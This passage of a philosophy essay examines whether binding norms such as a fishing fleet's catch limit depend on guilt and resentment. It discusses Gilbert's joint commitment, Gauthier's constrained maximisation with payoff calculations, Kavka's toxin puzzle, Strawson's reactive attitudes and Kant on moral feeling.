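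Hart's swindler shows that a person can have an obligation without feeling it. But the swindler may not accept the rule, and he lives among people who do have feelings about unpaid rent. The chess players are better evidence because they accept the rules. Even so, Hart denied only that accepting a rule requires a sensation of being under pressure. A sentimentalist can agree and still say that a critical attitude is partly a readiness to resent. Hart also wrote that the pressure behind moral rules may depend heavily on shame, remorse and guilt. He said that people regard criticism as justified, but he did not explain what justifies it. When people have decided to do something together, their decision might justify the criticism.

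### Plans that mesh

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) started with one person's decisions. A skipper who decides at breakfast to fish the north bank doesn't reconsider the south bank at every buoy. Having decided, the skipper loads the right nets and turns down conflicting plans. People with limited time and attention need intentions that resist reconsideration in this way, because they would get little done if they recalculated continually.

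Bratman then used the same ideas to explain how two people intend something together. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) sets out Bratman's 1993 version. You and I intend to paint the house together if each of us intends that we paint it. Each of us must also intend that we do so because of both these intentions and through plans that mesh, and all this must be common knowledge between us. If I plan to paint the house red all over and you plan to paint it blue all over, our plans don't mesh. We can still prefer different colours and bargain over them, because we have already settled that we will paint.

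Bratman builds shared intention from states of individual planners, none of which is an emotion. But he accepted that people can share an intention without owing each other anything. In one of his examples, two people enjoy singing duets, and each has said publicly that she may stop whenever she likes. He thought that when people who act together do have obligations, these often come from a promise or from a moral principle such as one proposed by T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon's principle is roughly that if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, you must do it unless they release you.

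That would oblige the crews to stop at forty even if they felt nothing. Gilbert objects that such a principle shows only that morality requires you to act, not that the other person has a right to your action or any special standing to demand it.

### Commitments nobody can cancel alone

Gilbert's account starts from an everyday exchange. Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop. Queenie slows down, and Rom asks her to hurry up or they won't have time to shop. She says sorry and walks faster. Later she stops and announces that she is going no further. Rom is taken aback and thinks she can't just decide that.

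By apologising, Queenie accepts that Rom was in a position to rebuke her. Rom's later reaction suggests that she needed his agreement to call off the trip. Gilbert argues that neither fact fits well with a set of personal intentions, because a person can have a personal intention without owing anybody anything, and can cancel it just by changing their mind.

Gilbert explains this by saying that the two have made a joint commitment. The commitment is in place once each has openly expressed readiness to commit them both and this is common knowledge. They are then bound to act, as far as they can, as a single body with that aim would act. Because they made the commitment together, they can only cancel it together, unless they had a different understanding at the start. People can jointly commit to a rule in the same way as to a shopping trip.

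Gilbert derives the right to complain from how the commitment was made. Each party helped to impose a constraint on all of them, and together they "put their dibs" on what each will do. In that sense Queenie's next mile already belongs partly to Rom, so he has the standing to demand it as his and rebuke her for withholding it. Gilbert distinguishes this standing from justification. If a rebuke would make Queenie dangerously ill, Rom would still have the standing to rebuke her, but he ought to keep quiet.

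These obligations are not moral ones. Gilbert holds that two people who agree to do something evil owe it to each other to do their parts, even though neither should do so all things considered. She says the same of someone who agrees to play tennis because the other person has threatened to blow up their house. Many readers will find this hard to accept. Gilbert answers that the threatened person may be right not to turn up, but would still recognise the other's standing to complain.

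*Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert's later reply to Bratman, imagines a customer called Dee who wants human-like creatures that can carry tables and play string quartets. Bratman's firm offers creatures that each keep their intention only while the other does. Dee worries that one of them might change its mind and walk off. Gilbert's firm offers creatures that understand joint commitments and can make them. They know that a joint commitment should prevail over their contrary desires, that they cannot cancel it alone, and that the others may rebuke them for breaking it. The specification includes no emotions, although Dee worries that the creatures will live in fear of one another's rebukes. The firm assures her that they will often help or encourage a straggler instead.

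If Gilbert is right, four crews that have openly agreed to the limit owe it to each other to keep to it, and a crew in fog cannot release itself from that obligation. Because they agreed, the crews have a right to complain if one of them exceeds the limit, a right Hume's rowers lacked.

Kopec and Miller argued in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2018) that joint commitment is neither sufficient nor necessary for shared intention. In their first case, a wartime government asks for volunteers to build a bridge, and every volunteer is secretly a conscientious objector. They all agree aloud to build it, and then each mislays equipment and mixes the concrete badly, so that they never finish. On Gilbert's account they are jointly committed, because they openly agreed. Yet it seems obvious that they don't share an intention to build it.

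Gilbert might reply that the volunteers were never ready to commit themselves. Kopec and Miller therefore offer a variant in which the volunteers are sincere at first and turn against the war later. Gilbert cannot easily say that their shared intention ended when their personal intentions did, because she holds that a shared intention can outlast personal ones. In one of her examples, two hikers can still intend to reach the top of a hill together after each has privately decided to stop halfway.

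The second case has two strangers in a grocery store. The manager offers each of them a $500 gift certificate if together they can bring the ingredients for an ice cream sundae to the checkout within twenty seconds. The ingredients are on opposite sides of the store, too far apart for one person to fetch everything in time. Before they can speak, a buzzer sounds. Each runs to the nearer side, glancing back to check that the other is doing the same, and they succeed. They clearly acted together, but Kopec and Miller think that neither could have rebuked the other for wandering off to do ordinary shopping. If this seems wrong, they suggest, it may be because we have a moral duty to help a stranger get $500 when doing so takes almost no effort. If the prize were only a mention over the loudspeaker, a rebuke would seem out of place.

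These cases count against Gilbert's theory of shared intention more than against the idea that a joint commitment creates obligations. The bridge-builders gave each other their word, so if one of them had been sincere, that person could reasonably have complained about the missing equipment. Like Hume's rowers, the shoppers work together without having agreed to, so they lack the standing to complain. Both cases fit the view that people owe each other cooperation when they have openly committed themselves to it, whatever they privately intend.

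The step from making a constraint together to owning one another's actions is harder to defend. Gilbert calls this ownership "intuitive", and someone who doesn't share the intuition may think she has redescribed the right to complain instead of explaining it.

### Giving up one's excuses

Philip Pettit's *The Birth of Ethics* (2018) gives an imaginary history of a community, Erewhon, whose members have language but no moral concepts. They depend on one another's reports about the world, so each wants a reputation for reliability.

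People who cooperate also need to tell each other about their own minds. Suppose a skipper reports an intention to stay off the north bank tomorrow, as an observer might report it, and is then found fishing there. The skipper has two convenient excuses: "I was wrong about what I intended" and "I changed my mind." Listeners know this, so they have little reason to rely on the report. They have more reason if the skipper speaks in a way that rules out the first excuse, which Pettit calls avowing the intention. Pledging it rules out the second excuse as well, leaving only practical excuses, such as a broken engine.

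A pledge is credible because breaking it would damage the reputation of the person who made it. The damage is greater if they have given up the usual excuses for failing to act, so others can rely on them more. Pettit argues that once people regularly speak for themselves and for one another in this way, they will come to hold each other to what they have said and have a use for concepts such as responsibility.

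Pettit's account explains why self-interested speakers would want to bind themselves, which Gilbert leaves open. None of its steps mentions emotions, but his Erewhonians are otherwise ordinary human beings, so one could suspect that the account depends on their feelings without saying so. It also relies on reputation, which gives the skipper in the fog no reason to keep a pledge if nobody will ever know it was broken.

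### When breaking the agreement pays

Gauthier's answer to Hobbes's Foole, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), does not depend on anyone discovering a broken agreement. Gauthier asked which of two kinds of agent would be better off. A straightforward maximiser always does what benefits it most, given what the others are doing. A constrained maximiser does the same, except that it keeps to fair cooperative arrangements with other constrained maximisers even when cheating would benefit it more.

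Constrained maximisers cooperate only with those they take to be constrained as well, so if everyone's disposition were visible, a straightforward maximiser would never get the chance to cheat them. The argument in favour of straightforward maximisation is that an agent gains more by cheating than by cooperating if the other party cooperates, and that the two kinds of agent do equally well if the other party doesn't. Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that this argument assumes others will cooperate with an agent whatever its disposition.

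Gauthier called real people "translucent", because others can judge their dispositions with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. He set the value of exploiting someone at 1 and of being exploited at 0. Non-cooperation is worth *u*′ and mutual cooperation *u*″, where 0 < *u*′ < *u*″ < 1. A share *r* of the population is constrained. When two constrained agents meet, there is a probability *p* that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained agent meets an unconstrained one, there is a probability *q* that it fails to recognise the other's disposition, while the other recognises its disposition and exploits it. In all other meetings, both parties get *u*′.

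A constrained agent starts from *u*′. It meets another constrained agent and they recognise each other with probability *rp*, for a gain of *u*″ − *u*′. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it is exploited and loses *u*′. Its expected utility is therefore

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

An unconstrained agent also starts from *u*′. With probability *rq* it exploits a constrained agent and gains 1 − *u*′, so it can expect

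*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger. Taking *u*′ from both sides and dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from being exploited, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer. If *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3 and half the population is constrained, the terms are 2 and 1, so constrained agents must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be exploited by a cheat.

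If we treat earnings as utility and divide the fishing payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 5, they fit the same scale, with *u*″ = 0.6 and *u*′ = 0.2.

| Share of constrained agents | *p*/*q* must exceed, in Gauthier's example | *p*/*q* must exceed, for the boats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 2.11 | 2.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 6.5 |

Suppose that half the boats are constrained and *p* is 0.6. If *q* is 0.2, a constrained boat earns 1.5 a night on average and an unconstrained one earns 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained boat earns 1.45 and the unconstrained one 1.6. If agents are no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart, *p* equals *q* and a constrained boat never earns more than an unconstrained one, because the first term alone is always above 1.

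For Gauthier, the crew in the fog benefits from its disposition before it leaves port, because the other crews would have left it out of the agreement if they had judged it likely to cheat when hidden. In people, visible emotions may help raise *p*. But agents that could show one another their decision rules would also raise it, whether or not they felt anything.

*Translucent Players* (2016) gives a simpler condition for cooperating in a single encounter. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. A player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *β*, but that if it decides to defect, the other will detect this with probability *α* and defect too. It expects *βb* − *c* from cooperating and (1 − *α*)*βb* from defecting, so cooperation is better when *αβb* is more than *c*. For example, if cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 4, and the player thinks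 the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperation is better only when the chance of detection is above one half.

### Fair terms without resentment

An agent that keeps its agreements still has to decide which ones to make. Gauthier thought it should be "narrowly compliant", accepting only terms that give it at least a fair share. A "broadly compliant" agent accepts anything better than no deal, and others will learn to offer it very little. A narrowly compliant agent would turn down low offers, as people do in the ultimatum game, but would do so as a matter of policy, without resenting the offer.

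Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses a flaw that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found in Gauthier's argument for narrow compliance, the disposition to cooperate only on fair terms. Narrowly compliant agents deter greedy offers, which benefits everyone, but each agent does better by accepting a poor deal when one comes along and leaving the deterrence to others. Refusing unfair terms is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. Koons's solution is for fair-minded agents to refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms from others, with anyone who deals with such people, and so on without end. If nearly everyone follows this policy, nobody gains by dropping it. But each agent must then find out a great deal about the others, including whom they are willing to deal with.

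### From a good disposition to a good act

Some game theorists would say that Gauthier's agents are incoherent, since a rational player cannot choose a payoff of 3 when 5 is available. Sugden replies that payoffs can represent what a person would prefer when choosing alone, which leaves open how the person should choose with others. He compares Gauthier's view with team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" and then do their parts. For example, two footballers have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if they both go left, 11 per cent if they both go right, and none if they split. The coach tells them both to go right, but either could object that this is only a good move if the other goes right too. Ordinary game theory gives neither of them a decisive reason to go right, but they have one if they ask what the team should do.

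The footballers, however, want the same thing, whereas fishing crews are tempted to cheat. Franssen argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's reasoning works only for one rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents face each other, each must choose its disposition given what the other will choose, and Gauthier's comparison of averages leaves that out.

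In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh separates the argument's claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition from its further claim that it is rational to act on it. The second does not obviously follow from the first. It might be advantageous to become someone who flies into a rage when cheated, but that wouldn't make the rage a sensible response. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) adds that Gauthier never explains how agents come to internalise the constraint.

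Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests both steps. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. You may not arrange outside incentives, such as a bet that you will drink, or have yourself hypnotised.

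In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a fortune if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon, whether or not you then drink it. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so if you expect to be rational tomorrow, you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something that you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just because it would be useful to have it. They need a reason to do what they intend.

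The crew's position is similar. It gains if the other crews believe, before they sail, that it intends to stop at forty. Once it is in the fog, with the others already holding back, stopping at forty only costs it money. If it can foresee that it will reconsider in the fog, it cannot sincerely intend to stop, and if agents are translucent, the other crews might notice.

Gauthier later argued that you should drink. When the time comes, you should compare how you will fare if you carry out the plan with how you would have fared if you had never adopted it. You are better off ill with a million dollars than well without it, so you should carry out the plan. Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, which he called resolute choice, and applied it to Gauthier's theory in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988). A resolute agent adopts the best plan available and follows it, even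 if recalculating along the way would lead to a different choice.

Bratman disagreed, although his theory also has agents stick to their plans. He thought it sensible to stick to an intention despite a passing temptation when you will later be glad you did. Someone who decides to stop after one drink will usually be glad the next morning to have done so, whereas someone who drinks the toxin when the money is already in the bank will only regret it.

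Bratman's test gives no clear result for the crew. If the crew cares only about earnings, it will regret the twenty crates it gave up, and it is in the same position as the toxin drinker. If it believes it owes the other crews restraint, it may have nothing to regret. A person who leaves the toxin in the glass lets nobody down, since the billionaire paid for an intention and received one. But the other crews agreed to hold back in return for the crew's own restraint, so on Gilbert's view the crew still has a reason to stop at forty after it has received the benefit. It can then intend to stop without deceiving itself about what it will have reason to do.

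But this works only for an agent that already treats a commitment as a reason. An agent that cares only about its catch can't start doing so by an effort of will the evening before it sails, for the same reason it can't win the million. Something about how it makes decisions has to change. Koons observes that Gauthier's argument presupposes agents who can alter their own decision procedures, and that an agent could get nearly the same effect by assigning the worst possible utility to deliberate breaches. An engineer could make either change to an autopilot. People have less control over how they decide, but many can rely on the prospect of guilt to make a breach unattractive.

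## Guilt and resentment as what makes a rule binding

Several philosophers defend the constitutive claim, which holds that the crews' readiness to feel guilt and resentment is part of what makes the catch limit binding. They reject the view that an agreement is binding without these emotions and that guilt only helps people keep it, by making it unpleasant to break.

### Strawson on demands

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson tried to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the idea that earlier causes fix everything people do. The philosophers he called optimists thought that blame and punishment could be justified even if determinism were true, because they steer people's behaviour in useful directions. Strawson agreed that they have this effect but thought the optimists had left out something vital. If we condemned people only to regulate them, we would be treating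 them as things to manage.

Strawson started from how much people mind about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Some excuses, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", remove resentment of a particular act, though you could still resent the person another time. Others, such as "he's only a child", change how you see the person. You then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to handle, train, cure or avoid them. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson thought you could negotiate with someone you saw this way, but not reason with them. Hobbes's prudent bargainers could therefore agree a whole treaty while taking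 only the objective attitude to one another.

Reactive attitudes can concern how others treat us (resentment, gratitude), how they treat third parties (indignation) or how we treat others (guilt, remorse, the sense of obligation). All of these attitudes reflect a demand that people show one another reasonable goodwill. Later sentimentalists have built on Strawson's claim that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." On this view, when the crews demand that every boat stop at forty, their demand consists in being prone to resent a boat that goes on fishing, and to feel guilty if the boat is their own. They do not make the demand first and then get angry to enforce it.

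A person can be prone to guilt and resentment and still be calm. Strawson denied that "indignant boilings or remorseful pangs" always come with blame, so a skipper who has not lost his temper in years may still be making the demand. Strawson doubted that we could recognise anything as human society if these attitudes were wholly absent. But his claim was about human beings, and he warned against treating one culture's habits as essential to morality.

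### Wallace and Gibbard on wrongdoing

R. Jay Wallace made Strawson's idea more precise in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). On his account, holding someone to an expectation means being susceptible to resentment, indignation or guilt if they violate it, or believing that such feelings would be appropriate. In *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence* (2024), he argues that this kind of anger makes norms "legible as requirements". If a crew responds to every breach with mild regret, the other crews may reasonably wonder whether the limit was only a recommendation.

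Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) applies the idea to moral wrongness. Roughly, an act is wrong if it would make sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with them, setting aside excuses such as extreme distress. Gibbard thought that when we say a feeling makes sense, we express our acceptance of norms that permit it.

This analysis can handle the case of the crew in the fog because it doesn't require anyone to feel anything that night. The crew that takes sixty crates has done wrong even if its members feel no guilt and nobody finds out, because guilt would make sense. Hart's swindler, who felt no pressure to pay his rent, is not a counterexample either.

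### Rawls on what disappears along with guilt

Rawls argued in *The Sense of Justice* (1963) that people who never did what justice requires would be incapable of resentment and would have no ties of friendship or trust. To explain how guilt might develop, he first imagined a small child who loves its parents and has no standards of its own for questioning their orders. When the child disobeys, it wants to confess and be forgiven. Later, people who join a fair cooperative scheme come to trust partners who evidently mean to do their share, and feel guilty about letting them down. Eventually they care about the principles of justice themselves, and can feel guilty about wronging strangers. Rawls considered only this last kind guilt in the full sense.

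He then argued that loving someone, by definition, includes being disposed to feel guilty after wronging them, just as it includes being disposed to fear for them when they are in danger, to enjoy their company and to grieve if they die. On this view, someone who could betray another person without guilt is not that person's friend. Rawls called this a necessary truth in 1963. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) was more cautious and treated the absence of guilt as evidence that the attachment is absent.

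Rawls also considered two egoists who cooperate only while it suits them. If one deceives the other and the deception comes out, the victim may be furious but cannot feel resentment, because resentment appeals to a principle that neither of them accepts. In the 1963 paper he went further, arguing that we owe justice only to beings capable of a sense of justice, since no others could complain of injustice on their own behalf. (It would still be wrong to be cruel to animals.)

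None of this quite shows that binding rules depend on feelings. The egoists can't resent each other because they reject the principles. This means that resentment requires accepting principles, whereas the sentimentalist needs to show that accepting principles requires resentment, or the capacity for it. Rawls came closer when he wrote that accepting moral principles is "normally sufficient" for having the moral feelings. If so, a person who never feels guilty probably doesn't accept the principles they profess. But this is a generalisation about human beings, and it may not hold for an agent built differently.

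### Helm on shared patterns of emotion

Bennett Helm's *Communities of Respect* (2017) connects feelings to binding norms more directly. Helm holds that caring about something consists in a pattern of emotions. In a talk at Biola University, he gave the example of caring about a car, which includes getting upset if a branch falls on it. It also includes fear when children play baseball nearby, an example Arruda discusses in her review of the book. Each emotion commits the owner to feeling others, so it would make little sense to fear for the windscreen and then feel nothing when a ball went through it.

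Helm thinks that respect for a community's norms consists in a similar pattern spread across several people. According to his chapter *Respect and the Reactive Attitudes*, resentment calls on the wrongdoer to feel guilt and on witnesses to feel indignation. If nobody responds in these ways, the resentment is, other things being equal, unwarranted. Suppose one skipper resents the boat that landed sixty crates, its crew feels guilty, and the other two crews are indignant. Helm thinks such patterns make up the crews' joint commitment to the limit and to one another as members of the fleet. In *Responsibility, Authority, and the Bindingness of Norms*, he holds that this commitment is what binds each member. His joint commitments consist of people's emotions and the emotions others feel in response, whereas Gilbert's require only that the parties openly express their readiness to be committed.

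Arruda doubts that a consistent pattern of emotions can justify the emotions that make it up. Members of a smuggling ring might consistently resent informers, feel guilty about talking to the police and be indignant when others do. Their rule of silence would then have the same emotional backing as the catch limit. This is a serious problem if Helm wants to explain what people ought to do. It is less serious if he only wants to explain what it takes for a community to have a norm, since a smuggling ring can have norms too.

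### The argument in three premises

Though these philosophers disagree about a good deal, we can put together an argument that draws on all of them:

1. A norm binds people only where others may hold violators to account.
2. Holding someone to account consists in having reactive attitudes towards them, or being prone to have them.
3. Reactive attitudes are affective states.

Therefore a binding norm requires affective states.

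Even if all three premises are true, the argument has a gap, because people may be entitled to do things they are unable to do. A landlord in a coma is still entitled to demand the rent. Similarly, resentment might be appropriate in a fleet where no boat can feel it. Gibbard's analysis allows for this because it concerns which feelings would make sense, whether or not anyone has them. To close the gap, a sentimentalist has to add that nobody is entitled to make a demand unless someone in the community is able to make it. Strawson's and Helm's accounts support that addition, but Gibbard's does not.

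### Chess and table manners

Some norms seem to involve nothing as serious as holding people to account. When a chess player moves a rook diagonally, the opponent points out the mistake and the player puts the rook back. Neither has any reason for resentment. Etiquette can work similarly. Philippa Foot observed in 1972 that its rules apply even to people who don't care about them, such as the rule that a formal invitation in the third person should be answered in the third person. A guest who scribbles "Thanks, see you there" has broken the rule, but few hosts would resent it.

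A sentimentalist can reply that the rule about rooks only defines a legal move. The players' understanding that they will play by the rules is what binds them, and a player who shifts a rook while the opponent is out of the room will cause resentment. Strawson pointed out that manners matter largely because of the attitudes they show. People forgive a slip made in ignorance because it lacks the contempt they resent in deliberate rudeness.

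This is a fair defence, but it limits the conclusion to norms that people owe it to one another to follow. Other norms, including most rules of grammar and chess, need only correction. The crews owe it to one another to keep to the catch limit, so the argument still applies to it.

People also blame when nobody has broken a binding norm. Portmore, in *Self-Blame, Non-Moral Blame, and Blame for the Non-Agential*, notes that people blame themselves for bad taste and poor athletic performance. A runner who is angry with herself over a slow race hasn't violated an obligation. So anger at oneself is not enough to distinguish an obligation from a disappointment.

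### Holding someone to account without resentment

T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) gives an account of blame that does not depend on anger. Suppose you learn that your friend Joe has been making cruel jokes about you at parties. On Scanlon's view, you blame Joe when you judge that his attitude has impaired your friendship and change your side of it accordingly. You might stop confiding in him, looking forward to seeing him, or being ready to drop everything to help him. You may well resent him too, but you could blame him without resenting him.

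The other fishing crews could similarly stop telling the offending crew where the fish are, stop relying on its word and leave it out of next season's agreement. A crew without emotions could do all of this.

Wallace thinks that resentment, unlike withdrawal, shows that a person is still invested in a relationship. It moves them to protest and to call for an explanation, which may lead to an apology and repair. By contrast, a shop that closes a customer's account after two bounced cheques has changed its relationship with the customer, but we wouldn't ordinarily say that it blames anyone. The shop is a good example against a bare policy of withdrawal, but a weaker one against Scanlon, who requires a judgement about the other person's attitude and can count a demand for an apology among the changes that judgement makes appropriate.

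Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) concentrates on the demand itself. If a man is standing on your foot, you could try to make him see that pain is bad, which would give anyone in a position to stop it a reason to do so. If you instead tell him to get off, you claim the authority to demand this of him in particular, and you presuppose that he can recognise that authority and hold himself to the demand. Darwall agrees with Strawson that people who resent someone implicitly address such a demand to them. But people can also address one in words, and the authority and competence Darwall describes do not obviously have to involve a feeling.

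The sentimentalist can ask what makes telling the man to move a demand, rather than a request or a threat. You seem only to have made a request if you won't mind at all when he ignores you, and you have made a threat, like Hart's gunman, if you will hurt him unless he moves. A demand seems to differ from both in that you will resent him if he ignores it.

Something other than guilt and resentment could fill this role, however. A crew that demands restraint from another boat can cite their agreement as the reason. It can drop the complaint if it learns that the other boat's scales were faulty. Otherwise, it can press for an admission and fewer crates tomorrow, and let the matter rest once it gets them. A gunman does none of this, and someone making a request has no standing to persist. The crew's demand differs from a threat or a request in the kind of reason given for it and the kind of response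 that settles it.

Some critics of blame would go further and give it up. Menges's *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* describes a proposal to replace blame with criticism that is less harmful and more productive, perhaps on the model of Martin Luther King and Gandhi. Wallace considers this unrealistic because people's lives are full of emotional dependence on others. He may be right, but his point concerns what human beings can manage. The example of King and Gandhi doesn't show that emotion is unnecessary either, since they may have pressed their demands without resentment but hardly without feeling.

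Wallace no longer makes the strong claim the argument depends on. He now offers his theory as an account of one form of accountability, and accepts that there are other ways to understand moral blame. Resentment may be an especially good way for people to hold one another to account, but that doesn't show that accountability consists in it.

### A judgement and a readiness to act

Even if holding people to account did consist in reactive attitudes, those attitudes might not involve feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame, Pamela Hieronymi has argued that the force of blame lies in the judgement that someone has shown ill will. Miranda Fricker observes in *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) that blame may or may not involve emotion. Rawls, who gave guilt an important role, held that characteristic sensations are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.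 In his view, it is often enough that a person sincerely says they feel guilty and can explain why in the right terms. He added that some disturbance of this kind may be necessary for someone to be overwhelmed by guilt.

If resentment is the judgement that someone has disregarded you, together with a disposition to protest, to withhold goodwill and to relent after an apology, then a boat could resent a breach without feeling angry. Wallace's definition of holding someone to an expectation seems to require even less, because it includes people who merely believe that resentment would be appropriate.

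A sentimentalist might object that a conscientious magistrate can meet this description. The magistrate judges that the defendant acted with contempt for others, is ready to impose a penalty, will reduce it for real remorse, and then thinks no more about the case. We would not normally call this resentment, because the offence doesn't matter to the magistrate personally. On Helm's view, it would matter only if the magistrate also had a pattern of other emotions, such as worry beforehand and relief afterwards.

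We could add these to the description too, so that the boat watches more closely when others are tempted to cheat, puts the agreement ahead of other goals, and relaxes its watch when the danger has passed. The sentimentalist could then accept that a functional emotion is enough, in which case reactive attitudes would be affective, but an agent with no feelings could have them. Alternatively, the sentimentalist could insist that an emotion must be felt. That would exclude the boat, but it needs an argument that the feeling contributes something to holding others to account, and Strawson's remark about boilings and pangs suggests that much of the practice runs without any strong feeling at the time.

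### Does guilt already contain the idea of wrongdoing?

Guilt can explain what wrongness is only if we can say what guilt is without mentioning wrongness, and many philosophers think we can't. *Deontic Moral Experience* (Ingram 2018) defends Gabriele Taylor's view that the thought of having violated an obligation is part of guilt, and this thought distinguishes guilt from regret and shame. Rawls also held that someone who feels guilty must explain the feeling by appeal to a moral concept, since fear of punishment, for instance, would explain only anxiety.

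But if guilt is partly the thought that one has done wrong, Gibbard's analysis seems circular. An act is wrong if it makes sense to feel guilty about it, and it makes sense to feel guilty about it if it makes sense to think it was wrong. Someone who didn't already know what "wrong" meant couldn't learn it from this analysis.

Helm accepts a circle of this sort. He holds that things matter to us only because our emotions form a rational pattern, and that our emotions form this pattern only because they respond to what matters. He does not think the circle is vicious, because in his view neither side comes first. That may be acceptable as a description of how emotions and values fit together, but it gives up the claim that emotions come first and explain the norm.

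Gibbard avoided the problem differently, by identifying guilt without using the thought. We can recognise fear by what triggers it and what it prepares an animal to do, even in animals that have no concept of danger. Guilt might similarly be the state that arises in response to other people's anger and moves a person to placate them. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who discussed the circularity problem in *Sentiment and Value* (2000), have also argued that sentimentalists need emotions that they can identify in some such way. They argue partly from emotions that persist against a person's better judgement, such as a fear of flying in someone who is sure the plane is safe.

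Guilt can persist in the same way. Taylor described a man who has given up his childhood religion and still feels guilty when he misses church. He seems to feel guilt without believing that he has done wrong. Taylor and Ingram reply that the thought that he has done wrong persists as part of the emotion, like a taboo, even though he finds no justification for it on reflection. Rawls described a similar case of a person from a strict sect who no longer believes that going to the theatre is wrong. He concluded that this person only has sensations resembling guilt, because they don't intend to apologise to anyone or stop seeing plays. D'Arms and Jacobson's reading has the advantage of taking people at their word when they say they feel guilty for no good reason.

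If guilt is just whatever placates anger, it can't explain by itself what makes a rule binding. It is a fitting response only to fitting anger, and a lot of anger isn't fitting. Wallace describes a boss who shouts at subordinates and throws plates at the wall to shift the blame for the boss's own mistakes. The staff may be desperate to placate the boss, but they haven't broken any rule. To distinguish the boss's anger from a justified complaint, Gibbard needs norms that determine when anger and guilt make sense.

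Those norms can't all depend on guilt in turn. Gibbard thought that accepting a norm is a separate state, which people reach largely by discussing what to do. It tends to guide what they do and say. A community without guilt or anger might still accept norms in this sense. It would have no moral wrongness as Gibbard defined it, but its members could have a catch limit and argue about whether forty was the right number.

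The circularity objection is weaker against Strawson, because he described resentment as a response to ill will or indifference. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, you can recognise the contempt without consulting a rule. But a crew may break the catch limit because it needs the money, without ill will towards anyone. The other crews can see this as disregard for them only if they already think the agreement entitled them to that crew's restraint.

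### Kant on duty and moral feeling

Kant would have rejected the idea that feelings make a rule binding. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagined a naturally sympathetic man whose own sorrows have extinguished his sympathy for others. Kant thought that if the man still helps people, purely because it is his duty, his action has a moral worth his earlier kindness lacked. In Kant's view, the man's duty to help never depended on how he felt.

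Kant did give a special place to one feeling, respect for the moral law, which he said reason itself produces in us. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he argued that when people compare their conduct with what the law requires, the law humbles their self-conceit. This is painful, but it removes an obstacle to the law's influence on what they do. Respect is therefore an effect of recognising the law's authority and cannot be the source of that authority.

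*The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) complicates the position by listing four things a person must have to be receptive to duty at all: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself. By moral feeling, Kant meant a susceptibility to pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. He argued that we can have a duty to cultivate this feeling but not to acquire it, because someone who entirely lacked it would be "morally dead" and could not become aware of being under any duty.

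Kant called these subjective conditions because they make a person receptive to duty but do not make the moral law valid. He could therefore hold both that the law's validity does not depend on feeling and that a human being without feeling could not be bound by it. The second claim might be enough for a sentimentalist who wants to show that every participant needs affect.

It isn't clear how far that claim extends beyond human beings. Kant said that we cannot attribute respect for the law to a supreme being, or to any being free of sensibility, because nothing in such a being would resist the law. A perfectly good will does what is right without experiencing it as a duty. So in Kant's scheme, beings who need moral feeling also have inclinations that pull against the law. An unfeeling boat in the fog fits neither description. Its goals pull it towards sixty crates, so it is not like a perfectly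 good will, but it has no pleasure or displeasure through which it could become aware of a constraint. If the boat could register a conflict with the agreement in some other way, and let that outweigh the extra catch, a Kantian would have to decide whether moral feeling matters because of what it does in us or because it is a feeling.

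## Emotions as what makes cooperation reliable

Someone can reject the constitutive claim, holding that we can define a norm without mentioning emotions, and still expect crews that feel no guilt to stop cooperating. On this view, people need emotions to solve a practical problem. Each crew wants the others to trust it when it could profit by cheating, but a crew that only calculates its own gain can't give them a reason to. The biologist Robert Trivers and the economist Robert Frank explained guilt and anger as solutions to this problem.

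### Guilt as a motive for making amends

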